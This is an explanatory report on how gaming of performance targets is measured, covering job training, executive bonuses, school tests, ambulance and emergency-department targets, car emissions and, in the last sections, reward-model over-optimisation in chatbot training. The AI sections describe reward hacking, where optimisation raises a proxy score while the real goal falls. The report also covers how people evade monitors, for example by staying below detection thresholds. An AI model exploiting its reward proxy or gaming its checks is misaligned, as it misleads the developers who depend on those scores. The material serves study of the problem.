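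Heckman and colleagues conclude that the measures may have given centres a reason to be less efficient. The evidence that the measures were unhelpful is stronger than the evidence that they were negatively related to the gains. Only seven of the 32 relationships were significant at the 10% level, four negative and three positive, and about three would be expected by chance alone. The estimated effects were also noisy. For women who left school before the tenth grade, the estimated gain over 18 months was $1,029, with a standard error of $643. Noise of that size would have kept the share of variation explained low even for a good measure. Still, of the six other studies that Heckman and colleagues review, four reached similar conclusions and two had mixed results.

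Results measured 13 weeks after trainees left usually predicted the effects less well than results measured on the day they left. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002), an earlier paper with the same title as the book, suggests one reason early results can mislead. Good training may encourage people to get more education, which lowers their earnings at first and raises them later.

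Many critics worried about cream skimming, in which centres choose applicants who will look successful instead of those who will gain most. How much this form of selection harms the goal depends on who gains. To estimate who gains, Heckman and colleagues assumed that trainees would have had the same rank in the earnings distribution without the programme. On that assumption, women between about the 20th and 90th percentiles gained roughly $800 each over 18 months, while those below the 20th gained nothing. A centre that picked the likely high earners would therefore have improved its official results with little effect, good or bad, on the total gain. It could still have failed the law's other aim of serving the people most in need.

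The comparison includes no period without rewards, so it does not show that the measures lost meaning because money depended on them. It also does not show whether the rewards made staff work harder. Harder work could have raised every trainee's earnings without changing which subgroups gained most.

### Executives and Economic Value Added

Sloof and van Praag studied US firms that began to base executives' bonuses on Economic Value Added, a trademarked measure from the consultancy Stern Stewart, using data from before and after the change. The measure is profit after tax minus a charge for the capital the firm uses. For example, a firm with $100 million of capital, an after-tax profit of $12 million and a capital charge of 10% has added $2 million. Executives therefore get no credit for profits that only match what investors could have expected to earn elsewhere.

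Most adopters made the change in the mid-1990s, and 71% of them used the measure as the only basis for short-term bonuses, so the shift in incentives was unusually sharp. Sloof and van Praag calculated the measure from published accounts with a flat 10% charge, without Stern Stewart's own adjustments. They used its year-to-year change because Stern Stewart recommended paying for improvement. They represented firm value with relative share returns, which compare the return on a firm's shares, including dividends, with the S&P 500 index. For each firm, they calculated the correlation between the two before and after adoption.

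The correlation could have fallen for reasons unrelated to bonuses, so they matched each adopter with a firm that didn't use such a measure. The table's second-to-last column is the difference-in-differences, the change among adopters minus the change among their matched firms.

| Partners chosen by | Years on each side | Adopters | Partners | Difference-in-differences | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
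| Industry and size (34 pairs) | 8 | .295 to .070 | .012 to .104 | −.317 | .006 |
| Industry and size (34 pairs) | 10 | .272 to .080 | .057 to .106 | −.241 | .025 |
| Earlier correlation (31 pairs) | 8 | .232 to .006 | .236 to .173 | −.164 | .029 |
| Earlier correlation (31 pairs) | 10 | .260 to .049 | .263 to .144 | −.093 | .135 |

Regression to the mean probably explains part of the large apparent loss of meaning in the first two rows. The adopters started with much higher correlations than firms of the same size in the same industry, apparently because boards tended to adopt the measure where it had tracked share returns well. Some of that good record was probably luck, so the correlation would probably have fallen even if executives had changed nothing.

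Choosing partners with similar earlier correlations separates this effect from a response to the bonus. These partners didn't adopt the measure, yet their correlations also fell, by .062 over eight years (about a quarter of the adopters' fall) and by .119 over ten years (more than half). The rest of the adopters' fall is the estimated effect of activation, which isn't statistically significant over ten years.

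Even the eight-year result is less secure than it looks. Sloof and van Praag used one-sided tests, which count only a fall as evidence, and a two-sided test would roughly double the p-value to .058. Their method also allowed a firm's correlation to be calculated from as few as three yearly changes. But the comparison may also understate the bonus's effect. If the measure really did suit the adopters better, then their partners' equally high correlations owed more to luck and would be expected to fall further, so the comparison attributes too much of the adopters' decline to luck and too little to the bonus.

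The evidence for gaming is more fragile. When adopters are compared with partners matched by industry and size, the eight-year difference-in-differences in covariance is −4.03 (p = .016). But the adopters' covariance fell by only 0.78, which is not significant. Most of the difference comes from the partners' covariance, which rose by 3.25. The result indicates gaming only if the adopters' covariance would have risen similarly without the bonus. That is a strong assumption, because covariance depends on the size of the swings in profits and share prices as well as on how closely they move together. If a firm doubles in size and its profits swing twice as far, its covariance doubles even if the correlation stays the same.

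To support the proviso about incentives, Sloof and van Praag rely on evidence that performance-related pay grew across large US firms in this period, but they have no direct evidence of what the executives did. Executives might have shifted reported profits between years or avoided investments that would pay off late. An earlier study by Wallace found that firms with this kind of bonus sold more assets and invested less than others, but it is hard to know whether the investments they gave up were good or bad.

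We also can't infer from the size of the fall how much value the firms lost. In Baker's terms, a fall is evidence that the angle between measure and goal isn't zero, but not of how wide the angle is. Sloof and van Praag stress that Economic Value Added could still have been the best measure available. To estimate the loss, they would have needed to know what the firms would have been worth under ideal incentives.

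The most important assumption is that share returns can stand in for the value of the firm. In principle, a share price reflects all the profits that investors expect, including distant ones, so it should fall when an executive cuts a promising research project. But if inflated profits mislead investors, the measure and the share price rise together, and the correlation stays high when it should fall. Investors may also expect the new bonus to improve the firm, in which case the share price can jump when the bonus is announced, and returns will be ordinary when profits later improve. The correlation would then fall even though the bonus had worked.

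Executives in this period also had an incentive to push up the share price, because they held growing stakes in their firms. Any trick that raised both profits and the share price for a few years would have strengthened the correlation between them, even if it left the firm worth less in the long run. A cleaner comparison would use an audit measure, a second measure of the same goal that carries no rewards.

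## How has gaming of public targets been measured?

An audit measure can detect gaming that the before-and-after correlation test misses. For example, if useless drilling raises marks equally in every school, a second test of the same knowledge will show no matching gain.

### Texas and the national test

In the 1990s Texas tested pupils in reading and mathematics every year with the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills. Pupils had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the scores affected the evaluations, and sometimes the pay, of teachers and principals. Scores rose so fast that people began to speak of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the rise with results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which samples of pupils take across the United States and which has no consequences for schools or pupils.

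Klein and colleagues divided the change in the average score by the standard deviation of scores on the same test, because pass rates depend on where each test sets its pass mark. Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders gained 0.31 standard deviations in reading on the state test but only 0.13 on the national test. Black and Hispanic pupils gained more on the state test, up to 0.49, while pupils of colour as a group gained 0.15 on the national test. The national gains were only about 30% to 40% as large as the state gains. By comparison, small classes in Tennessee raised third-grade reading scores by about 0.25 standard deviations.

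The results looked better in fourth-grade mathematics, where scores on the national test rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996. That was well above the rise in the rest of the country, so Texas pupils did learn more, but the gains on the state test were larger still. The two tests also gave different results on racial inequality. On the national test, the gap between black and white fourth-graders in reading was one standard deviation in 1998, slightly wider than four years earlier. On the state test the gap had been shrinking, and by 1998 it was about half as large.

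Texas published its questions after each test, and the next year's questions looked much like them. Many schools spent a lot of class time on practice, and some hired outside contractors to help. Klein and colleagues think narrow preparation plausibly explains the difference, but they didn't study what schools had done, and comparing two tests can't establish the cause.

The comparison also can't measure inflation exactly. If Texas taught skills that only the state test covered, some of the gain missing from the national test was real learning. But some pupils may already have been scoring near the maximum on the state test, which would have limited its gains and hidden part of the inflation. More pupils were also dropping out or repeating a year, which would raise average scores on both tests without any learning. Texas was excluding more pupils with disabilities from the national test,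 which would raise its average too. Low effort on the national test is less of a problem than it seems, because the comparison uses only changes in scores, and pupils who never try hard will score lower every year.

Another team at the same research institute, RAND, had recently praised Texas for its gains on the national test. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes how the two findings seemed to conflict, but they are compatible. The other team compared Texas with other states after adjusting for pupils' backgrounds, while Klein and colleagues compared two tests within Texas. A state can teach better than similar states and still have inflated scores on its own test.

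The national test produces no results for individual schools, so it can't show where the inflation occurred. Klein and colleagues gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. Schools that did well on one of these tests usually did well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88, but the correlations with schools' state test results were only −0.07 to 0.21. Among individual pupils, the correlations with the state test were a fairly normal 0.42 to 0.53, so the state test still distinguished between pupils but apparently no longer between schools. We would expect this pattern if some schools coached much harder than others. With only 20 schools, though, a correlation of 0.1 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.36 to 0.52, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise because they hadn't chosen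 the schools to be representative.

### Audit questions inside the test

A separate audit test is often unavailable, and pupils may take it less seriously. In *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, Koretz and Béguin (2010) proposed putting audit questions into the high-stakes test itself, so that the same pupils answer both kinds of question on the same day with the same motivation.

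Suppose a state exam always tests the slope of a line with a graph showing two marked points, and teachers learn to drill pupils on such graphs. An audit question would test the same skill in an unfamiliar form, perhaps with a table of numbers. In the first year, 60% of pupils answer the familiar question correctly and 50% the audit question. Five years later, the figures are 80% and 55%. The initial 10-point difference is uninformative because the audit question may have been harder. But the difference has since grown by 15 points, which suggests that about three quarters of the 20-point gain on the familiar question doesn't reflect improvement in the underlying skill.

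*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reports the first three trials, which used mathematics tests in three grades where researchers had already documented inflation. The audit questions behaved as expected in many cases, even though the design was biased against finding inflation. This is encouraging, but detecting inflation that researchers already know about is easier than measuring an unknown amount.

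Few test-makers have taken up the idea, though it is still needed. The Nonpartisan Education Review, which is critical of Koretz, quotes him as writing in 2020 that the few efforts at such redesign "have not affected practice". *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook for the field, repeats the conclusion that evidence that a test is valid when stakes are low is not enough to justify using it for accountability.

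### Ambulance times just under eight minutes

If a target has a sharp cut-off, the records can contain signs of gaming even without a second measure. People have a reason to move cases from just outside the target to just inside it, so cases pile up just inside the cut-off and are missing just outside it. Economists call this bunching.

In the early 2000s the government in England gave each part of the National Health Service an annual rating of zero to three stars. For ambulance services, one of the most important targets was to reach 75% of category A calls (those that may be immediately life-threatening) within eight minutes. A service that badly missed its main targets got no stars, and its chief executive might be fired. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that three of 32 services met the eight-minute target in 2000–01,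 the year before star ratings began, and 26 of 31 met it in 2004–05.

*What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that health inspectors found evidence of "corrected" response times in a third of ambulance services. The number of calls normally falls gradually as response time increases, with no jump at the eight-minute target. When the inspectors plotted the times, some services had a spike at eight minutes and a sudden drop just after it.

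To test whether a jump was larger than chance would produce, the inspectors fitted a line to the number of calls at each response time between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes, then extended it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00. They compared this prediction with the actual number. In most of the cases they judged significant, the actual number lay outside the 95% prediction interval.

This method can exaggerate the number of altered records. Suppose a service truly answers 60 calls in the eighth minute and 50 in the ninth, and its control room changes the times of 20 late calls so that they fall in the eighth. The records will show 80 and 30. Someone who expected the two minutes to look alike would conclude that 50 calls were missing from the ninth, when only 20 had moved. The line has a similar problem because the inspectors fitted it to the minute that the altered calls had inflated. It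 is safer to estimate the counts on both sides of the target using only times further away.

Even so, the inspectors estimated that the most dramatic alterations improved a service's result by at most 6%, while reported performance had improved by up to 20% since 1999. Comparisons with the rest of the United Kingdom also suggest that much of the improvement was real. Wales and Scotland adopted the same target without star ratings, and their services were still reaching fewer than 60% of these calls in time in the mid-2000s. Wales lowered its target after missing it, first to 65% and then to 60%. Within England, services improved much less where the ratings gave them little reason to. No target required them to reach less urgent calls within eight minutes, and only one service reached 75% of those calls that quickly in any year from 2000–01 to 2004–05.

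Bunching reveals only the gaming that happens near the cut-off. Services had wide discretion over which calls to class as life-threatening, and the share they put in category A ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues downgraded calls they expected to reach late, although the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. Some services started the clock later than others. Some allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people in eight minutes. None of these practices would necessarily leave a spike, and moving ambulances requires no false records. A government audit in 2006 found that six of the 31 services had failed to record response times accurately, in some cases because the clocks in the control room and the ambulance showed different times.

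A spike can also have causes other than gaming. One service had spikes at every whole minute because staff had rounded the times they entered by hand. Crews may also drive faster when they are about to miss the target, which brings more calls within it and gets help to patients sooner.

The target was meant to save lives, and the government had estimated that meeting it could save up to 1,800 people a year from fatal heart attacks. Yet many staff felt that saving a patient they had reached in 8.01 minutes counted as a failure. Bevan and Hamblin recommended also recording how often a patient's circulation returned after a cardiac arrest. If response times improved but this figure did not, inspectors would have reason to ask how the services had achieved their faster times. The health service later changed the target for the most urgent calls to seven minutes and based it on when the right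 vehicle arrives, as Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* explains.

### The four-hour target and deaths

A similar target required English emergency departments to admit, transfer or send home nearly all patients within four hours. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004. In 2004–05, official figures showed that 96% of patients stayed no more than four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey reported the same. The survey served as an audit measure, though patients may misremember how long they waited, and those who had a bad experience may be more likely to respond.

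Bevan and Hood report that emergency waiting times clustered at four hours, though less sharply than ambulance response times did at eight minutes. They also list several ways hospitals met their emergency targets. Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring them. Some kept patients outside in ambulances until the department was confident it could see them within four hours. A separate target gave hospitals 12 hours to find a bed for each emergency patient they admitted, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds.

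Other hospital targets also did harm that would not appear as a spike in the data. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how far the reported improvements were genuine or how much unmeasured harm had offset them.

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) estimated how the four-hour target affected patients, using records of 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013. By then the target required 95% of patients to leave within four hours. A hospital that missed it in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment for treating one.

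Gruber and colleagues had no untargeted group of English hospitals to compare with and no systematic data on waiting times from before the target, so they estimated the undistorted distribution from the distorted one. They counted the visits in each ten-minute interval, fitted a smooth curve to the counts outside the range of 180 to 400 minutes, and used the curve to estimate what the counts within that range would have been without the target. They set the lower limit where the distribution began to change sharply, and chose the upper limit so that the number of extra patients before four hours equalled the number missing afterwards. They estimated that the target shortened waits by 21 minutes, or 8%, for the patients it affected, and that those who would otherwise have stayed beyond four hours left 59 minutes sooner on average.

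Measuring the effect on deaths is harder because the target changes which patients leave before four hours. Suppose that without a target, 1,000 patients would leave shortly before four hours, of whom 20 would die within a month, and another 1,000 would leave later, of whom 40 would die. With the target, 500 of the later patients leave before four hours instead. If shorter waits have no effect on health, and these 500 are typical of the later group, we should expect 20 + 20 = 40 deaths among the 1,500 patients. If only 34 die, the target has reduced deaths by 15%. But the death rate among patients leaving before four hours has still risen from 2% to about 2.3%, so simply comparing these rates would wrongly suggest that the target increased deaths.

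Using a more elaborate version of this calculation, Gruber and colleagues found that the target reduced deaths within 30 days by 14% among affected patients. After a year the reduction was 3%, mostly because many more of the patients had died by then regardless of the target. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more patients. The extra admissions involved little further treatment, so hospitals seem to have used them largely to end the time counted towards the target. These admissions helped to raise the government's payments for inpatient care by roughly 5%.

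The extra admissions might themselves have saved lives, so Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients. Waits and deaths fell by different amounts for patients with more and less severe conditions, but the target had similar effects on their chance of admission. When they compared patients who arrived when the wards were more or less crowded, the effect on admissions varied but the effects on waits and deaths did not vary much. Most of the reduction in deaths was among patients with conditions known to benefit from fast treatment. Shorter waits are therefore the more likely explanation for the fall in deaths.

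The spike at four hours is thus a poor measure of harm. It shows that doctors were responding to the target, and some of their responses were wasteful, but patients still gained from being treated sooner. Measuring only the spike would count those gains as distortion.

The 14% estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the patients who left sooner were typical of those who would have stayed beyond four hours. In the example above, if doctors had hurried through healthier patients, of whom only 14 rather than 20 would have died anyway, we should have expected 34 deaths and the whole benefit would disappear. Gruber and colleagues checked for this using characteristics such as age and found little sign of selection, but their data didn't include how ill a patient looked, which a doctor can see.

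They also checked whether staff had entered false times. Genuine times should end in each digit from 0 to 9 about equally often, and by this test fewer than 1% of the records looked false. The test would catch a clerk who always typed 239 minutes, but not one who subtracted 20 from every late time. But false times alone wouldn't prevent deaths, so they can't easily explain why deaths fell.

The estimate covers only the short-run effect of the deadline, with staffing and computer systems held fixed. It leaves out any benefit from the reorganisation that the target had already prompted, and any harm to people outside the department, such as patients whose operations the hospital cancelled. It also can't measure the time patients spent in an ambulance before the hospital recorded their arrival.

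### Emissions on the road

The European Union has limited the average carbon dioxide emissions of each carmaker's new cars under rules it adopted in 2009. Officials measure compliance in a laboratory, but they can also measure how much fuel the cars burn on the road, and few legal rules have a second physical measurement like this.

The usual measure of divergence is the percentage by which on-road emissions exceed the official figure. Except for the last row, the estimates in the table come from *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), a report by the International Council on Clean Transportation. The last row comes from *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, an analysis of official data by the campaign group Transport & Environment.

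| Year of registration | Official test | Petrol and diesel cars, including hybrids without a plug | Plug-in hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | 4% | – |
| 2016 | Old | about 37% | – |
| 2018 | New | about 8% | – |
| 2021 | New | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | New | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | New | 19% | 401% |
| 2024 | New | – | about 500% |

Some gap between laboratory and road emissions is normal, so growth in the gap is better evidence of gaming than the gap itself. But the percentage gap can also grow without gaming, because if hills and air conditioning always add the same number of grams per kilometre, that addition becomes larger relative to official emissions as cars become cleaner. This effect can't explain most of the early growth. Even if official emissions had halved after 2001, a constant addition would have raised the gap only from 4% to 8%, not to 37%.

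The new laboratory test, which the EU began to introduce in 2017, brought the gap down sharply. The later jump from 8% to 18% mostly reflects a change in how the gap was measured. The figure for 2018 comes from drivers who recorded their fuel use on a German website, while the figures from 2021 come from meters inside the cars. The drivers' records give a gap of only 11% to 12% for 2021 to 2023. Both audit measures show the gap rising slowly.

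Article 12 of Regulation 2019/631 requires the European Commission to monitor whether official laboratory figures remain representative of real driving. New cars registered since 2021 must carry a meter that records the fuel or electricity they use and the distance they travel. Manufacturers collect the readings wirelessly or when a car comes in for repairs, and since 2023 national authorities have also collected them at routine inspections. Owners can refuse to share their readings. The European Environment Agency compares the readings with the laboratory figures. Its dataset for 2024 covers about 9 million cars registered between 2021 and 2024.

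In the Commission's first report on these data, the gap between on-road and official emissions for cars registered in 2021 was 23.7% for petrol (34.6 grams per kilometre) and 18.1% for diesel (27.8 grams), according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. Díaz and colleagues get a lower combined figure of 18% for the same year, using a later dataset and different processing. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted an average of 145 grams per kilometre on the road, compared with an official figure of 24.

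The plug-in gap is so large mainly because official emissions are calculated using too high a share of electric driving. T&E puts the assumed share of distance driven on electricity at 84% for 2021 to 2023 and the actual share at 27%. Suppose a car emits 170 grams per kilometre on its engine and nothing on its battery. With 84% electric driving it averages 27 grams, but with 27% it averages 124. T&E also finds that these cars emit about 68 grams per kilometre even in electric mode, because the engine starts when the motor isn't powerful enough. Including that raises the average to about 142. These results are close to the figures for cars registered in 2023, which had an official average of 28 grams and emitted 138 on the road, according to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*.

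A bad assumption by regulators isn't gaming by carmakers, although it rewards them for selling cars that few people plug in. The meters measure the size of the gap but can't show how much of it comes from the assumption and how much from gaming. The ratio of on-road to official emissions also rises when the official figure falls. Between 2023 and 2024, on-road emissions rose by about 5% while official emissions fell by about 15%. Even if on-road emissions had stayed at 138 grams, the ratio would have risen from 4.9 to nearly 5.8.

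Díaz and colleagues estimate that, across all new cars, official emissions fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023 and on-road emissions fell by 15%. Among cars with an exhaust pipe, official emissions fell by 16% and on-road emissions by only 1%, so almost all of the on-road reduction came from people buying electric cars. The most recent estimates are less certain because the meter data covered 41% of the petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 but only 13% of those registered in 2023.

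Regulators used the data to correct the plug-in formula, lowering the assumed share of electric driving in 2025, and plan to lower it again in 2027. Carmakers want to cancel the second correction, and a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future ones, according to newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026). Compliance currently depends only on the official figures, but the Commission has until 31 December 2026 to report on a mechanism that would adjust each manufacturer's average from 2030 to account for the gap.

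### Who pays for the gap?

A large gap doesn't mean an equally large loss for car buyers. Suppose a carmaker can lower a car's official emissions either with technology that adds €1,500 to its cost and saves the driver €1,000 in fuel, or by tuning the car for the test at almost no cost. If the carmaker tunes the car and competition forces it to pass on the whole saving, the buyer pays €1,500 less for the car and €1,000 more for fuel, a net gain of €500. If the carmaker keeps the saving, the buyer loses €1,000. Either way, the extra emissions harm other people.

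Buyers can also lose by trusting the official figure and choosing the wrong car. Reynaert and Sallee weighed this harm against lower prices in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (2021), using simulations of the European car market. Under a wide range of assumptions, the benefit of lower prices outweighed the harm, so buyers gained overall even when they mistakenly trusted the ratings. Governments that tax cars by their official emissions lose revenue, as Díaz and colleagues point out, and may also subsidise the wrong cars. Measuring the full damage therefore requires a model of prices and of what people would otherwise have bought, in addition to fuel-meter data.

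### When the audit measure becomes a target

Attaching rewards to an audit measure gives people a reason to manipulate it. If a state paid schools for their results on audit questions, teachers would start to drill those too. In the earlier example, the share of pupils who answer the audit question correctly might then rise from 55% to 75%. That would nearly close the gap with the familiar question, but it could mean either that the pupils had learned about slopes or that their teachers had found out what the audit questions look like. Test-makers would have to keep inventing new forms of question and trying them on uncoached pupils to find out how hard they were.

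Ambulance services could evade a test for bunching even more easily. Control room staff who know that inspectors look for spikes can record a late response as 7:10 instead of 7:59, or downgrade the call. Bevan and Hood illustrate the problem with the case of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. An analysis of past data found that statistical monitoring of deaths would have identified him in 1988. But he seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion. If he had known the threshold that would trigger an investigation, he would probably have stayed below it.

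Bevan and Hood recommend making the checks less predictable, with random visits and some uncertainty about what inspectors will measure and when. They compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know where the cameras are but not which ones are switched on. Gaming also has to have consequences once it is detected. Inspectors identified the Wiltshire ambulance service as one of the worst offenders in 2003, yet its control room altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

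If the EU adjusts carmakers' averages from 2030, the fuel meters will become part of the target. Carmakers will then have a reason to make the meters read low, and they install the meters and collect much of the data themselves. They must already show that the meters are accurate, and readings from routine inspections provide a check on the data they submit. No rewards would depend on drivers' own fuel records, so a growing difference between those records and the meter readings would be a warning sign. Targeting the meters could still be better than targeting the laboratory test, since tuning a car for the laboratory does nothing for its emissions on the road. A carmaker that can't tamper with the meters has to sell cars that burn less fuel.

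## What happens to the goal as an AI system optimises a proxy harder?

As an AI system optimises a proxy harder, the proxy score often keeps rising while a stand-in measure of the goal rises, levels off and then falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Divergence is easier to plot in AI training than in schools, hospitals or car markets, because researchers can vary the optimisation pressure, repeat the run and score the stand-in at every step. A government that toughens a target has to wait years for a single result. Researchers usually plot both scores against optimisation pressure, and measure divergence by the gap between the curves or the size of the stand-in's fall.

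### Two ways to push a proxy

For a chatbot, the proxy is usually a reward model. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second model to predict their choices. This reward model can then score any answer to any question.

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimise against those scores. The chatbot writes n answers to the same question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This method only selects among answers and doesn't change the chatbot. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the chatbot after each batch of answers to make high-scoring ones more likely. After thousands of steps, the chatbot may write answers that it would almost never have written before.

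### Pressure in nats

To put both methods on one scale, researchers measure how far the optimised system has moved from the original. If the original gives answer y with probability π₀(y) and the optimised one gives it with probability π(y), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum, over all answers, of

π(y) × log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Suppose a model answers "yes" half the time and "no" the other half. If training makes it answer "yes" 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. If it always answers "yes", the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

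OpenAI explains in a post on measuring Goodhart's law that if someone keeps drawing answers until one lands in a chosen set, the optimisation pressure, measured as KL divergence, is minus the logarithm of that set's probability. Keeping only the top 1% therefore applies a pressure of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. The same measure can be applied to the cut-offs used to select pupils.

The divergence for best-of-n is slightly lower, at log n − (n − 1)/n. Rank all possible answers by proxy score and let u be an answer's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere, so its density is 1. The best of n answers has density nuⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near the top. The divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) for the winning answer. This equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/n. The result is 0.64 nats for n =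 4 and 3.17 for n = 64, so going from 4 to 64 answers gives five times the pressure. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 answers to every question.

### The curves of 2022

The best-known plots come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, who used models from the GPT-3 family. Paying people to judge answers at every level of optimisation would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) instead. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as the better answer. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised against those models.

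They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and found that two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the goal rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the goal peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the goal peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

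The table uses invented coefficients for best-of-n: α = 1, β = 0.25, and a proxy score that rises by 1.2 for each unit of d.

| n | KL (nats) | Proxy gain | Goal gain | Gap from the lower slope | Gap from the bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.14 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.92 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 1.48 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.80 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 2.50 |

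The goal score peaks at about n = 150. By n = 60,000 it is hardly better than at n = 4, although the proxy score has quadrupled.

The last two columns follow an interpretation that Gao and colleagues offer. They attribute the difference in initial slope to ordinary regressional error, which would make the goal rise more slowly than the proxy but at a constant rate. They attribute the bend mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation makes answers less and less like those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, for example, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The curves alone can't confirm this interpretation, because causal failure would affect the slope in the same way as regressional failure, and noise with a heavy enough tail could also produce a bend.

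Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-n after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The curves bent less for larger reward models and for those trained on more data, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same comparisons four times didn't. A chatbot five times larger started with a higher score, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

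They also tried a common safeguard, subtracting a penalty for KL divergence from the reward. The penalty made training settle at a lower divergence but did not change the gold score at any given divergence, so it worked like stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, which makes KL a poor unit for comparing methods. A chatbot that switches to British spelling moves away from the original model without becoming more or less helpful, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a lot. When Gao and colleagues plotted the goal against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. KL is useful for comparing runs of one method, but a developer who finds a "safe" number of nats for best-of-n learns little from it about reinforcement learning.

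The curves are also averages over many questions, and the results for single questions are much less regular. When the model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, its best of ten answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, and the gold score fell to −0.34. But the best of 30,000, a muddled answer about potholes, had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge answer. The pothole answer counts as a success because the experiment measures only how far a small model departs from a larger one. The curve doesn't measure any difference between what labellers prefer and what they need.

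Collecting new comparisons during training and refitting the reward model can delay the peak. If a run of length d is split into k equal rounds, and α and β are the same in each, the reinforcement learning formula implies an extra gain of βd log k. With β = 0.25 and four rounds, the extra gain is 0.35 for each unit of d. It comes entirely from reducing the bend, and fresh labels don't change the lower slope. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it, and it can't hold for very short rounds.

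### What later work changed

Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on people's comparisons and have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that they have the same problem. With GPT-4's judgements as the stand-in goal, the share of comparisons that the trained model won followed the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of answers didn't remove the decline in the win rate and may have made it worse, so length was more a symptom than the cause.

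Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. The attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence.

The argument treats the worth of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A system that stays within K nats of the original can gain at most σ√(2K). For best-of-4 with a perfect proxy, that limit is 1.13σ and the actual gain is 1.03σ. The amount of data sets a second limit. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest, so the system can do no better than pick the best of 2M draws, whose expected value grows only as √(log M). Once K is large enough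 to reach this second limit, optimising harder brings no further gain.

The practical advice is to let K grow with log M. With ten times as many comparisons, K could increase by about 2.3 nats. The formula also depends on the share of answers that are relevant to a given question, which nobody knows, so it is more useful for adjusting K than for choosing its initial value.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, increasing M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. This is strong evidence that extra data have sharply diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact formula, because log M accounted for 99.0%. With larger proxies and error-free labels, √(log M) fit clearly better than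 the alternatives. They searched only up to n = 8,192, or about 8 nats, so they would have missed any later peak.

The theory explains why the goal stops rising but not why it falls. Its ideal proxy scores each answer at its expected value given the data, and optimising it harder never lowers the goal on average. The theory also assumes that comparing two answers gives no information about a third, but the trained proxies had to score answers to 128 questions that were not in their training data. The good fit therefore supports the formula more than the reasoning behind it.

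### Why the goal turns down

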